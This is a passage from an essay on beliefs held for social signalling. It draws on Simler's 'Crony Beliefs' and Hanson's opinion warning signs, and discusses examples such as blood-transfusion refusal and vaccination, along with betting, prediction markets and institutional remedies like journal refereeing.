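Blood transfusions are a hard case for this prediction. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse them because they read the Bible as forbidding people to take in blood. In most years this belief does a member no harm, because nobody offers her a transfusion. After a serious accident, the chance that it matters may be close to 1, and some members still refuse and die. A member who accepts blood and doesn't repent may lose her congregation and many of her friends, but refusing can't preserve those relationships if she dies. She may refuse because she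 thinks that God forbids transfusions and will reward her for obeying.

A signalling theorist could reply that social rewards produced the belief when holding it carried little risk. If she came to believe it sincerely, she can't stop believing it just because she is now in hospital. This seems plausible, but it means the inequality describes how people acquire marker beliefs better than how they act on them. It also means a belief that carries little risk on average over a lifetime can still be fatal.

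*The willingness-to-pay for Caplanian irrationality* argues that people demand irrationality even when it isn't free, and gives failure to vaccinate children as an example. But refusing a vaccine can carry a fairly small risk when nearly everyone else has had it. Suppose catching measles would do a child $20,000 worth of harm. If an unvaccinated child has a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching it this year, the expected harm from refusal is $4. In an outbreak that raised the chance to 1 in 20, the expected harm would be $1,000.

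Parents seem to respond to this difference. When measles broke out in Clark County, Washington, in 2019, orders for the vaccine rose several-fold. Many of the parents who then sought it had probably put off vaccination without being firmly against it. Those who still refused may have sincerely overestimated the vaccine's dangers, a mistake people can make without a social motive.

### Groups that reward accuracy

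Believing something to win respect doesn't make a person unreliable if her group respects people for being right. Suppose members of such a group have a 90% chance of professing a claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. By the same calculation as before, hearing one member profess the claim raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 90%. Professing it is still a signal, and the belief may still mark the group if outsiders don't know the evidence or don't care about it.

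Sleat (2023), in *Truth and Loyalty*, rejects the idea that loyalty and truthfulness are opposites. He distinguishes identities in which people will revise any commitment that conflicts with the truth from those in which at least one commitment is exempt from revision. On his view, loyalty to the second kind leads people away from the truth, though they may still care a great deal about it. Sleat says that conspiracy theorists value truth highly almost by definition, but they tend to choose their methods and authorities to support what they already think.

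His example of a truthful identity is the American one that the diplomat George Kennan described in a 1946 telegram from Moscow. Kennan wrote that the Soviet government picked facts to support an outlook it already had, whereas Americans constantly tested their outlook against the facts. Whether or not this was accurate, it gave patriotic readers in Washington a reason to revise their opinions.

But people who are proud of being truthful also have an identity to protect. Sleat warns that they may deceive themselves about how truthful they are, and that their criticism may antagonise people who don't share their identity and drive those people further from the truth. A commitment to truthfulness at least gives people a reason to look for such self-deception.

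Simler's example in *Crony Beliefs* is the forum Less Wrong, whose members agreed to judge each other by how accurate their beliefs are, or at least by behaviour that goes with accuracy. Behaviour is easier to judge than accuracy, but judging by it is also easier to exploit, because a member can learn to attach probabilities to everything he says without getting better at predicting what will happen.

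### Warning signs

Simler thinks people treat beliefs differently depending on what the beliefs are for. He is grateful when a neighbour corrects him about the start time of his daughter's football match, because he wants to be there on time, but he thinks people tend to protect socially useful beliefs from correction. He expects such beliefs to be abstract and of little practical use, and expects people to advertise them, be overconfident in them, accept weaker evidence for them, and be reluctant to bet on them. He considers strong emotion, such as pride in a belief or anger when somebody challenges it, the best sign that a belief serves a social purpose.

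Hanson listed twenty signs that a person's opinions serve more to signal loyalty and ability than to estimate the truth. The website Farnam Street reposted the list as *Opinion Warning Signs*. Some signs would also fit a person who reasons badly in private, such as going easy on sloppy arguments from one's own side or finding it hard to list objections to one's position. Others point more specifically to an audience. A person may lose interest in a topic when she doesn't expect to talk about it, or struggle to be enthusiastic about something until she knows that others oppose it. These signs are more useful for telling signalling from other kinds of motivated reasoning.

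Neither list comes with evidence of how well it works, and false alarms could be common. Suppose 30 of a woman's 100 opinions are mainly signals, and a challenge makes her angry about 24 of those 30 and 28 of the other 70. Only 24 of the 52 opinions she gets angry about, or 46%, are signals. Her anger raises the chance that an opinion is a signal from 30% to 46%, but the opinion is still slightly more likely not to be one. A campaigner against slavery in 1800 would have shown several of the signs, because he felt strongly, was uncomfortable taking a middle position, and didn't want to raise the status of slave owners.

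Hanson doubts that self-examination helps much. *Show Outside Critics*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, points out that people can fool themselves into thinking they are overcoming a bias when they aren't. It recommends finding capable critics who have an incentive to look for flaws, as the Vatican did with its devil's advocates and journals do with referees. Such critics can examine the evidence for a belief directly, without needing to know why anyone holds it.

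### Bets as a test

Bets penalize people for mistaken beliefs that would normally have no consequences for them. In remarks that the economist Arnold Kling quotes on his blog, Hanson says that a statement can seem obviously true until someone asks "wanna bet?", and then the speaker immediately starts to wonder how he could be wrong.

For example, a man says he is 90% sure that his party will win the next election. A friend offers to pay him $10 if it wins, in return for $50 if it loses. If he really is 90% sure, he should expect to gain $4. If he is only 60% sure, he should expect to lose $14. Refusing the bet would suggest that he is less confident than he says, though he might also dislike gambling or suspect that his friend knows something.

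In *Crony Beliefs*, Simler wrote that hardly anyone can act on a belief about climate change in a way that benefits them only if it is true. A reader on Less Wrong objected that people could bet on future global temperatures. This is right, and it shows that the low stakes of many beliefs can be raised. But nobody can settle a bet about whether God is three persons or whether a war was just, and a bet on the climate in 2060 may pay out too late to interest anyone.

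In a prediction market, a trader can buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents roughly means that traders think the event has a 70% chance. People who bet out of loyalty tend to lose money to those who don't, which should push the price back towards an accurate estimate, though this can be slow. For several weeks after the 2020 American election, prices in some markets still implied around a one in ten chance that Donald Trump would win. Fees and limits on stakes made it less worthwhile to bet against his supporters.

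The experiments that paid people small amounts for accurate answers narrowed the gap between the parties but left most of it, which suggests that many people would willingly bet on what their party tells them. Losing money repeatedly on wrong bets might teach them more than one small payment in a survey, but the experiments were too short to test this.

### Changing the rewards

Hanson thinks it is a mistake to assume that people with inaccurate beliefs need more education, because they may already have the balance they want between accuracy and social rewards.

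Simler illustrates another objection with his imaginary company, which employs the mayor's nephew to please the city council. An executive who doesn't know why the nephew was hired notices his bad work and introduces performance reviews. Either the company fires the nephew and the council takes revenge, or the other managers have to work harder to protect him. Simler expects much the same to happen when someone learns critical thinking while her friends keep rewarding the same beliefs. He would rather teach critical thinking to everyone at once, so that people start to lose respect for careless reasoning.

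An essay in Phenomenal World draws the same distinction and argues that political polarisation is more like overfishing than poor eating. Teaching people about nutrition can help if they are choosing food badly. But fishermen who empty a lake are each making a sensible choice, so a government has to change their incentives, for instance by fining them for overfishing.

Hanson suggests giving people other ways to send the same signals. He compares mistaken beliefs to teenage smoking, which he thinks won't fall much unless teenagers are offered another way to look independent and worldly. Someone who supports a bad policy to show that she cares about the poor could show it better by volunteering at a food bank. Jordan and Rand's experiments on outrage offer some support for this, since people expressed less anger at a selfish person when they also had the chance to share money. But the experiments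 measured anger and didn't test whether people would give up false beliefs.

A substitute for a belief also has to reach the same audience and show the same thing. Volunteering may show that someone is kind, but it won't show that she is loyal to her party, because the party's opponents volunteer too. By this reasoning, beliefs that signal a virtue should be easier to replace than beliefs that signal membership.

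Hanson also suggests delegating decisions to institutions that tie social rewards more closely to accuracy, such as political parties and academic journals. A scientist may want her colleagues' admiration as much as a churchgoer wants his congregation's, but a good journal makes her show her data to referees who would enjoy finding a mistake. Hanson gives no evidence about how well such institutions work, and they can go wrong as other groups do. If all the referees share a political opinion, they may go easy on a paper that supports it. An editor could send the paper to at least one referee who would prefer the opposite result.
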